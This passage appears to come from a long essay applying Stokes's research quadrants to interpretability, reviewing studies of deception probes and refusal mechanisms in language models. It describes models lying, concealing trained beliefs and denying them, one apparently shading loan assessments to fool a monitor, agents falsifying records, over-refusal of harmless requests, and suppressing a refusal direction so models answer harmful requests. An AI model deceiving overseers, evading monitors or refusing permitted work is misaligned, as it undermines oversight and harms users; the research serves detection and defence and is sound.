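Researchers have tried to estimate how much work falls in each of Stokes's cells, mostly by surveying academics. In one survey reported by the Centre for Business Research at Cambridge, 35% of the research funded by Britain's Research Councils fell in Pasteur's quadrant and 21% was pure basic research. *Pathways to impact and the strategic role of universities* (Hughes and Kitson, 2012), a paper from the same centre, used more than 22,000 responses from UK academics and a survey of businesses to study how universities exchange knowledge with the outside world. A later survey of over 18,000 academics, published by NCUB, a British body that promotes links between universities and business, again found that most research was user-inspired or applied.

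With samples this large, it is hard to argue that only a few unusual geniuses work in Pasteur's quadrant. But the academics were describing their own work at a time when British policymakers were asking publicly funded researchers to demonstrate impact, so some may have made it sound more useful than it was. The share of research in a cell also doesn't measure how much that research achieves.

The surveys suggest why achievement is hard to compare. According to the Centre for Business Research's *Academic Survey (2016-2017)*, academics who don't work with outside organisations are more focused on basic research and are unlikely to start doing so. If people sort themselves this way, a difference in output between two quadrants may come from the people rather than the way they work. The centre suggests that this sorting may be an appropriate kind of specialisation. If so, pushing everyone towards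 Pasteur's quadrant could make some of them less productive.

### Do "Pasteur scientists" achieve more?

The closest thing to a test comes from Japanese research on photocatalysis, which uses light to speed up chemical reactions. *How do collaborations with universities affect firms’ innovative performance?* (Baba, Shichijo and Sedita, 2009) examined whether firms that worked with "Pasteur scientists" were more inventive. It covered 455 firms that had each applied for at least five patents in the field.

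These "scientists" are organisations. Baba and colleagues sorted 248 universities and public research institutes by their patent applications and by the average number of citations to their papers. They called the 23 that were above average on both "Pasteur scientists". Another 31, with well-cited papers but few patent applications, were "Star scientists", the counterpart of Bohr's cell. Nineteen were Edison organisations, with many patent applications but less-cited papers, and the other 175 fell into none of these groups.

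They then compared each firm's total patent applications with the number it had made jointly with each type of organisation, taking account of the firm's own publications and number of inventors. The estimated coefficient for Pasteur organisations was 0.171, so doubling the number of joint applications with them went with

2^0.171 ≈ 1.13

times as many patent applications in total, a rise of about 13%. (The article prints this as 1.13%, although a footnote gives the multiplier correctly.) For Edison organisations the rise was about 10%, and for Star organisations there was no clear effect.

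The result doesn't show that Pasteur organisations are better partners than Edison ones, because their coefficients differ by 0.037, which is less than the standard error of either. The result for Star organisations is weak partly because an organisation counted as a Star only if it had ten or fewer patent applications, which left little room for joint ones.

Joint applications also count towards the firm's total. Baba and colleagues consider this a minor problem because only about a tenth of the applications were joint. But the average firm had 33.2 applications, of which 1.6 were joint with Pasteur organisations. Doubling those 1.6 raises the total by 4.8%, more than a third of the 13%, even if the collaboration has no other effect.

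Inventive firms may also attract the best partners. In *Sources of success in advanced materials innovation* (2010), Baba, Yarime and Shichijo concluded that "core researchers" inside the firms, who both publish papers and apply for patents, drive the most effective collaborations. A good university partner and a firm's ability to make use of one may both matter, but the 2009 study can't separate their effects.

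The 2009 article gives a good, detailed account of one collaboration. In 1989 Akira Fujishima and Kazuhito Hashimoto, of the University of Tokyo, discovered that materials coated with titanium dioxide break down contaminants under weak ultraviolet light. Hashimoto wanted to stop toilets and basins from yellowing. Researchers at TOTO, which makes them, told him that nobody would pay for that unless the coating also removed odours. Working together, they found that coated surfaces could clean themselves and kill bacteria, and TOTO sold its first antibacterial tiles in 1994. The discovery in 1995 that ultraviolet light makes water spread across the coating led to self-cleaning tiles and films that keep car mirrors from fogging. Over about ten years the partnership produced 27 joint patent applications, four products and four joint papers.

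This is a convincing modern counterpart to Pasteur's work in the brewery. It may also be exceptional, since the two professors each had more than 115 patent applications by 2002, while the university scientist with the next highest number had 34.

Shichijo and colleagues looked at scientific success instead, using 1,957 papers by 66 laboratory heads in the same field. They sorted the heads by patents and average citations, this time splitting each measure at the median. The 21 Pasteur scientists published an average of 61.5 papers each, compared with 21.2 for the 13 Bohr scientists and 27.3 for the ten Edison scientists. Pasteur scientists also published across a wider range of disciplines than Bohr scientists.

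The large difference in papers could be due to the size or age of the laboratories, which the comparison doesn't account for. An established professor with a big group has had more time and help to produce both papers and patents. Shichijo and colleagues warn against treating the cells as personality types. Junior researchers have good reason to work as Bohr did, because it produces publishable results more steadily, and then to change once they have a secure job.

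Whether Pasteur or Bohr scientists are cited more depends on how they are compared. In a statistical model that allows for a paper's age, journal and number of authors, having a Bohr scientist among the authors was associated with about 44% more citations, and having a Pasteur scientist with about 26% more. Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the Pasteur advantage was about 25%, and the Bohr advantage disappeared. Shichijo and colleagues conclude that Bohr scientists do better on average, but Pasteur scientists do better among the papers with the highest impact. Without the model's adjustments, however, both groups average about 35 citations per paper. Citations also helped decide who counted as a Bohr or Pasteur scientist, so the advantage of both groups over the others shows very little.

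### A comparison that would settle it for interpretability

The Japanese studies count patents as a sign that a use guides the research. In interpretability, where researchers mostly share results as papers and code, this rule would put nearly everyone with well-cited papers in Bohr's quadrant. It would also put Keynes there, although Stokes placed him in Pasteur's. Photocatalysis researchers could also quickly test whether their work met the real need, because TOTO could coat a tile and see whether it stayed clean. Interpretability researchers who worry about future models have to rely on proxy tasks instead.

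The studies make it less plausible that attention to use generally ruins science, since the laboratories that patented most also published a lot. They give almost no support to the ICML paper's claim that interpretability researchers would innovate faster by moving towards Pasteur's quadrant, because they compare different people and don't show what would happen if the same people worked differently.

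A fairer test would start with teams that have just solved a practical problem in a model. A funder could randomly assign each team to spend the next three months either trying to explain why its solution works and when it will fail, or working on a new practical problem. A year later, evaluators who don't know the assignments would check which teams had a solution that still worked on the newest models. They could also check any predictions the teams had made about failures. Random assignment would prevent better researchers from choosing one group, and giving both groups equal time would account for the practical work the first group gave up.

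Such a test would need many teams. Suppose that 10% of the teams that move on have a solution that still works after a year, and that explaining the first solution raises this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or nearly 400 in all. A fellowship programme with 40 suitable projects a year would take about ten years to collect them, so several programmes would have to pool their results, or accept that they could detect only a much larger effect.

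## Probing for deception

Researchers try to tell from a model's activations whether it is deceiving somebody, because a capable model could give a false answer that looks exactly like an honest one. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. But a probe trained on honest and dishonest examples will use any difference that separates them, and its makers often can't say which difference it found. If people can trust such a detector anyway, building one is purely applied research, which belongs in Edison's quadrant. Otherwise, researchers have to find out what happens inside a model when it lies, which is use-inspired basic research and belongs in Pasteur's.

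### How to build a lie detector

The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) used only the model's answers. After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model a fixed series of unrelated questions, including one in a made-up language, and a classifier judged from the answers whether the model had lied. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a detector that used a model's activations instead. Later researchers call it the Apollo probe and compare their own detectors with it.

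Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They paired short factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words off each statement, recorded the activations at a single layer for the last five remaining tokens, and trained a linear classifier to tell the honest condition from the deceptive one. The probe's score for a new answer is the average of its scores for every token.

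Researchers must choose how high the average score has to be before an answer is flagged as deceptive. They usually base this threshold on how many false alarms they will tolerate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the probe on answers to everyday requests and aimed for a threshold that 1% of those answers would exceed. At that threshold, they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers. Their tests included roleplays that encourage deception and an insider-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading bot. The bot receives a tip, can trade on it against company policy, and must then report to its boss.

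The 96% depended on how the threshold was set. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the released code. The method sets the threshold so that 1% of everyday *answers* exceed it, whereas the code pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* exceed it. With the published method, detection on the roleplays fell to 73.2%.

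An invented example shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose that 98 of 100 everyday answers are 300 tokens long and contain no token scoring above 0.1. The other two are five tokens long, and every token scores 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. These ten high-scoring tokens are 0.03% of the total, so the pooled method sets the threshold no higher than 0.1. Both short answers then raise false alarms, so the false alarm rate is 2% of answers instead of 1%. Getting back to 1% requires raising the threshold to 0.5, and the probe then misses every deceptive answer that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

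Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was unstable. Small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change how much deception the probe caught.

### Rare lies and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but honest answers may vastly outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers a day and one in a thousand is deceptive, which makes 100 deceptive answers and 99,900 honest ones. A probe with 96% detection and 1% false alarms raises 96 true alarms and 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

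96 / (96 + 999) = 8.8%

or about one in eleven. With 73.2% detection the share is 6.8%, so the correction changes it only slightly. The rarity of deception matters far more. If one answer in ten were deceptive, the original probe would raise 9,600 true alarms and 900 false ones, and 91% of its alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true when deception is rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without any loss of detection.

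A stricter threshold usually reduces detections, sometimes by a lot. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its probe for falsification scored a falsified record higher than an innocent one in about 98% of random pairs. But it caught only 56.8% of the falsified records with a threshold set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% with one set for 1%. Halving the allowed false alarm rate removed two thirds of the detections, so an even smaller share of the remaining alarms would probably be true.

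In the same experiment, the records came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the records afterwards. The probe must therefore have relied on something GLM could pick up from the records, not on direct access to Gemini's intentions. Such a probe may be enough for an auditor looking for falsified work, but the result gives no reason to expect it to catch a lie that leaves no visible sign in the records.

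False alarms also matter less if an alarm only starts an investigation. In the example, reviewers who read the 1,095 flagged answers would see about 1% of the day's output and 96 of its 100 deceptive answers, although they would still have to recognise the deception. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the *weak hope* for lie detectors. The detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Their *strong hope* is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Knowing exactly what the detector responds to is central to the strong hope but not necessary for the weak one.

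### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It includes lies from models whose prompts make them lie and from models trained to lie. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method performed near chance in many of its settings. Another team found that probes like Apollo's worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the worry that more capable models might be harder to probe.

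Cooney and colleagues tested this on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They compared four detectors: the Apollo probe, the unrelated questions, a second language model that judges the first one's written reasoning and answer, and their own *Did-You-Lie* probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. All four tended to do better on more capable models, which is somewhat reassuring about prompted lies.

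They also fine-tuned two closely related models into 13 versions that conceal something. One assumes that the user is a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and then denies it.

The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

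| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had also used that reasoning to check that the models held the hidden beliefs.

To find out why the probes failed, the researchers put the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt to a model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe scored 0.5 here too, so it failed because of this style of lying and not only because of fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower scores on the fine-tuned models. The comparison doesn't show what either probe measures.

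The Apollo probe still carried some information on the trained models, where it scored a lie above an honest answer in about 75% of random pairs. But the threshold, which had been set using everyday chat, was in the wrong place. Someone with labelled lies could move it. A developer looking for unknown lies has no such labels and, without knowing what the score measures, would have to guess where to put the threshold.

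Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, give another reason for caution. They trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments, and the best were more than 90% accurate. They repeatedly found a direction that worked, removed it from the activations and looked for another. This turned up between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. The model may represent deception in many overlapping ways, or some of the directions may track things that merely accompany deceptive arguments in that dataset, such as a more insistent tone. Probes based on either kind of direction would score well on the same data but could fail on quite different lies.

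### Did the model lie at all?

Every score so far depends on someone having correctly labelled the lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai (who had helped to build the Apollo probe) and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to say what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

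Misleading behaviour may be only a reflex, as when a threatened opossum plays dead, or it may be strategic, as when a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit without representing the reason for it. A detector of strategic deception should perhaps not flag the habit, but whoever scores the detector has to know whether the model was acting on a plan or out of habit.

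The model may also be role-playing. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach. When the president asks, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes snapping to attention, then replies that all the documents are secure. It seems to be writing fiction, and an author isn't lying when a character lies. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, so a probe that does well on it may detect role-playing rather than deception.

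Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, although it readily dropped the MASK characters when they told it to stop roleplaying. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe the prompt, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was sincere.

These problems occur in existing datasets. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one part of Liars' Bench, in which the model under test is asked dangerous questions and may deliberately answer them wrongly. The checker's judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies, in many cases probably because the answer keys were wrong.

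Asking a model whether it is hiding something is unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training to hide anything, said yes when Cooney and colleagues asked if it had a hidden objective. A model's written reasoning is better evidence when it contains an explicit plan to deceive, but a detector validated only on such cases may miss deception that never appears in the reasoning. Researchers can train a belief into a model, but then they have to check that the training worked. This is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. To check for the belief, Cooney and colleagues tested their models on new tasks where it should matter. The versions trained from the two base models used the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases on average, which is good evidence of a belief but some way from proof.

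Smith and colleagues use a modest definition of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. This works well for a dog, because people know roughly what dogs want and can infer a dog's beliefs from its actions. They are less sure what a language model wants or how to infer its beliefs, and a chatbot's only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues therefore call for research on how a model's beliefs persist or change from one context to another. The demand for a lie detector has led to this basic question, much as M. Bigo's failing vats led Pasteur to ask what fermentation is.

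### How a model tracks what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of how a model keeps track of the beliefs of characters in a story. David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, co-wrote the paper. In the stories, two characters each fill a container and may or may not see what the other does.

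Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the second drink. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses the marks for Carla and the cup to look back and find the mark for the second drink, then uses that mark to look back again and fetch the word "coffee". If the story states that one character can see the other, a further step updates the beliefs of the character who can see.

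They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. In the second story Carla comes first and her cup contains tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". If the copied activations contain the answer itself, the model should say "tea" in the original story too. But if they contain only the reference "first drink", it should say "beer", which is wrong in both stories. In Llama 3 70B, copying the activations just before the answer from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying them from beyond layer 56 produced "tea". The effects were consistent across 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The answer "beer" is strong evidence that the model uses the reference to find the drink.

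The beliefs in the experiment belong to characters and follow from a few sentences of text. A model's own beliefs, if it has any, depend on everything it learned in training, and the experiment doesn't show where to find them. Still, lies are often hard to label because what a model takes to be true can differ from what the character it is playing would say. If researchers could locate both in the same model, they could tell acting from lying without relying on the wording of the answer.

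### Probes for dangerous requests

Google DeepMind already uses probes on Gemini for an easier job than detecting deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts can label the examples without determining what Gemini believes, because the harm is in the request. For example, someone who asks how attackers broke into Equifax in 2017 may well be a student, while someone who asks how to carry out a particular attack probably isn't.

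The researchers could also choose a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

The main technical problem was length. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and it missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts. Invented scores show why. Say that a harmful request has 200 tokens scoring 3 each, and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens the average is

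(200 × 3 − 200 × 1) / 400 = 1

and the probe raises an alarm at any threshold below 1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the same request leaves the average at about −0.999. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. It missed 3% of the long attacks. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

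The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks every prompt, and has a similar overall error rate. Passing the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to give fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error are wide. The probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another model disguised as part of a story.

None of this required explaining how Gemini represents a cyberattack. The team let AlphaEvolve, an automated system that writes and improves programs, search for probe designs, and one did about as well as the team's own. People can put limited trust in a detector like this without understanding it, because they can make a long prompt or a disguised attack and measure what happens, but they can't yet make a strategic lie to test a detector in the same way.

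### Placing the studies

Sam Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a black-box classifier. That excludes the Gemini probes, and the Apollo probe when it serves only as an alarm. The study of lookbacks clearly counts as interpretability because it explains how the model computes its answer.

Stokes's scheme sorts research by its aims, so it can give a different answer. Cooney and colleagues treat all their detectors as black boxes, but they aim to learn, in general, when lies become detectable. The table applies the four placement questions to the published work, which is only indirect evidence of why the researchers stopped where they did.

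| Study | Why this problem? | What ends the work? | What counts as success? | What general claim remains? | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Developers need to catch deception | A working probe | Detection at 1% false alarms | A simple probe can separate some honest and deceptive answers | Edison, near Pasteur |
| Boxo and colleagues | Developers need to catch deception | A probe and a count of directions | Accuracy on deceptive arguments | Many directions carry information about deception | Pasteur, near Edison |
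| Smith and colleagues | Nobody can check a detector without good labels | An account of why labelling fails | Cases that expose wrong labels | What it takes to attribute beliefs to a model | Pasteur |
| Cooney and colleagues | Auditors need to know if detectors work | A comparison on better-verified lies | Balanced accuracy | How detection varies with capability and training | Pasteur, near Edison |
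| Prakash and colleagues | To learn how models track beliefs | A tested mechanism | Correctly predicted changes in answers | Nearly the whole result | Bohr |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini needed a cheap monitor | A probe fit for production | Few errors at low cost | Something about probe design, little about models | Edison |

*AgentDecept* also belongs near Edison's quadrant, since it offers its probes as extra evidence for audits. The placement of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work is the most debatable. An easier way to catch the same lies would have removed most of their probe's purpose, but it would still have been interesting that a direction learned from simple statements carries over to insider trading.

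Work on probing for deception falls into two of Stokes's quadrants, and the lookback study, which may help that work, falls into a third. Much as Stokes described, researchers tried to build a useful tool, found they couldn't tell whether it worked, and had to ask what it means for a model to believe something.

### What would earn a detector trust?

Cooney and colleagues suggest a contest in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to catch them without too many false alarms. The red team would have to verify the models' beliefs by a method that the blue team's detector doesn't use, and train some of the models to evade the detector.

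If a detector kept winning such contests, people could reasonably trust it without knowing how it works. Suppose that it would fail on more than 5% of all kinds of lie. Its chance of succeeding on 59 kinds chosen at random is then less than

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so an unbroken run of 59 would be good evidence that it fails on fewer. Cooney and colleagues had seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and the Apollo probe didn't get through those. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can choose at random from the lies that future models will tell.

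An explanation of the detector might make up for some of the missing examples, and the same contest could test this. Before each round, one group would see only the detector's past results, while another would also get an account of what the detector reads and how the model uses it. Both groups would list the lies they expect the detector to miss. If the group with the explanation predicts the failures better, developers have a practical reason to pay for such explanations. If that group does no better over many rounds, developers would get more from spending the money on more tests.

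## Explaining how models refuse requests

Refusals are easier to study than lies because they are usually explicit, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so researchers can label most cases by reading the answer. Developers also have a practical reason to care about refusals, which makes refusals a good test of research in Pasteur's quadrant. Studying them should teach researchers something general about how models work, and that knowledge should help people build safer models.

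### One direction in thirteen models

Developers train chat models to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones, but in early 2024 researchers still understood little about how refusal worked inside the models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) because they expected reliable refusal to matter much more once models could take actions in the world. Neel Nanda supervised the project about eighteen months before his team at Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic turn.

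The researchers first looked for a refusal circuit, the connected components that produce refusals. They found its rough outline but learned little from it, so they looked for a direction in the activations instead.

They computed the direction as a difference of averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the markers that come between the end of a request and the start of the answer. For layer ℓ and marker t, the direction is

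r(ℓ, t) = average of h(ℓ, t) over harmful requests − average of h(ℓ, t) over harmless requests

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at that layer and marker.

Take a model with only two activations. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The direction is

(5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)

Adding the direction to the activations of the first harmless request changes them from (1, 2) to (4, 1), which are the activations of the first harmful request. If the model then refuses, the direction influences whether the model refuses requests.

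Each combination of layer and marker gives one candidate. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. They did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models answered many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. These results show that the direction affects what the models do.

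The intervention barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, for example from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama 3 70B. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss, so the direction might represent more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof. They said they didn't know what the direction meant, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

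### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal is somewhat like a lamp wired through several switches in a row, where opening any one of them turns the lamp off. Finding one switch that controls the lamp doesn't show that it is the only one.

They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until it controlled refusal in both ways while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. On TruthfulQA, this direction reduced accuracy by 40% less on average than the one computed as a difference of averages. Part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from an imprecise direction and not from refusal itself.

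Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that all control refusal. For example, if (1, 0), (0, 1) and every direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), control refusal, then these directions form a two-dimensional cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

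Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a change at an early layer passes through many later computations. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard called *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if suppressing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In a small Gemma model, suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, which suggests they don't all act on the same mechanism.

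However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the original direction. They acknowledge that this bias may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

A single direction is still enough to change how often a model refuses. The revision matters more for protecting refusal, because protecting one direction may leave others open to attack.

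### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model may refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" because it represents the request as harmful, or because the word "kill" triggers a refusal out of habit. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang, Bau and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes.

Researchers compared activations at the last word of the request with activations at the last marker before the answer, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the last word, but those for refused requests at the last marker. Harmful requests that a model accepted showed the opposite pattern. These mistakes suggest that the models detect harm while processing the request and form the refusal slightly later.

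The researchers then used differences of averages to compute a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction, so the refusal rate alone could not show whether the directions did different things.

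So they instead followed a harmless request by asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker, because a refusal might also begin with "No". The refusal direction could have made the model judge the request more harmful while still pushing it towards the word "No". Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings, but any wording in which a refusal-like word means "harmless" would have the same problem. Asking whether the request is safe would avoid it, because "No" would then mean that the request is harmful.

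If the separation is real, it partly answers the question that Arditi and colleagues left open. They took their direction from the markers after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a signal to refuse. The separation would also mean that a model can comply with a request that it represents as harmful.

### Tracing a refusal back to its reason

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic returned to studying circuits with a better tool. They approximated the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using features that are easier for people to interpret. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", as in "I apologize", so they traced which features had contributed to that word.

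One request was for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. To refuse, it has to recognise that the combination is dangerous, which it can't tell from either word alone.

The researchers also examined 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. Features for particular dangers, such as a hidden way into a computer system, fed into features for harmful requests in general, which led to a refusal. These specific features were mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Sets of features learned from such text alone contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggested that a model learns about many kinds of harm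 in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to refusal.

Haiku also declines to answer when it lacks information, through a partly different mechanism. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it didn't know. Features meaning roughly "can't answer" seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people suppress them. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, much as Ferrando and colleagues had made a model invent facts. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it refuse the same question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also usually had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

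*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports something similar in a much smaller Gemma model, using three requests that the model was on the verge of either answering or refusing. Strengthening an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse a request about a laboratory experiment, and the wording of the refusal matched the feature.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, that exceed the model's abilities, or that treat it as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction did change the wording of the refusals. For example, adding the direction from requests that treat the model as human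 led it to stress that it wasn't.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style. This fits Anthropic's account, in which different reasons lead to a shared response. Their work also limits the original result, because they suppressed a direction learned from safety refusals and the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. They tested only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

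### Training models to refuse more reliably

Developers can make a model harder to trick by attacking it during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. This takes a lot of compute, because constructing one attack may require thousands of model evaluations. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) used the refusal direction to develop a method that needs less compute.

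They studied four types of attack on three models. The attacks looked very different as text, but all tended to shift the model's activations away from the refusal direction. To test whether the attacks depended on this shift, they restored the direction to its usual strength for harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working.

Yu and colleagues therefore suppressed the direction while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it had to learn to refuse without the signal it could most easily use. They recalculated the direction throughout training because it could shift as the model changed. They report that this made all three models significantly more robust to a wide range of attacks, preserved general abilities, and took considerably less computation than existing methods of training against attacks.

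The method relied on a direction that predicts refusal and an explanation of why different attacks work. The explanation gave the researchers a reason to expect that one internal change could stand in for all the attacks. Yu and colleagues believed that the attacks made harmful requests look safe to the model. Zhao and colleagues later found that this sometimes happens when an attacker uses persuasion, while other attacks often weaken the refusal signal and leave the judgement of harm in place. The training could work in either case, so it didn't need the whole explanation to be right.

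### Detecting harm and avoiding needless refusals

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a detector called Latent Guard. They computed the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at the end of the request. They then compared each new request with the two averages:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

A positive score means "harmful". For example, if the two similarities average 0.62 and 0.55 over the layers, the score is 0.07 and the detector flags the request. The baseline was Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

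| Requests the model had handled wrongly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmful and persuasively reworded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |

Across all 15 comparisons, including those for two further types of attack, Latent Guard did better in 11, worse in three and equally well in one. It also needs no second model, because it uses activations that the model already computes. But the comparisons used only requests that the model had got wrong. A developer would also need to know Latent Guard's false-alarm rate on ordinary requests.

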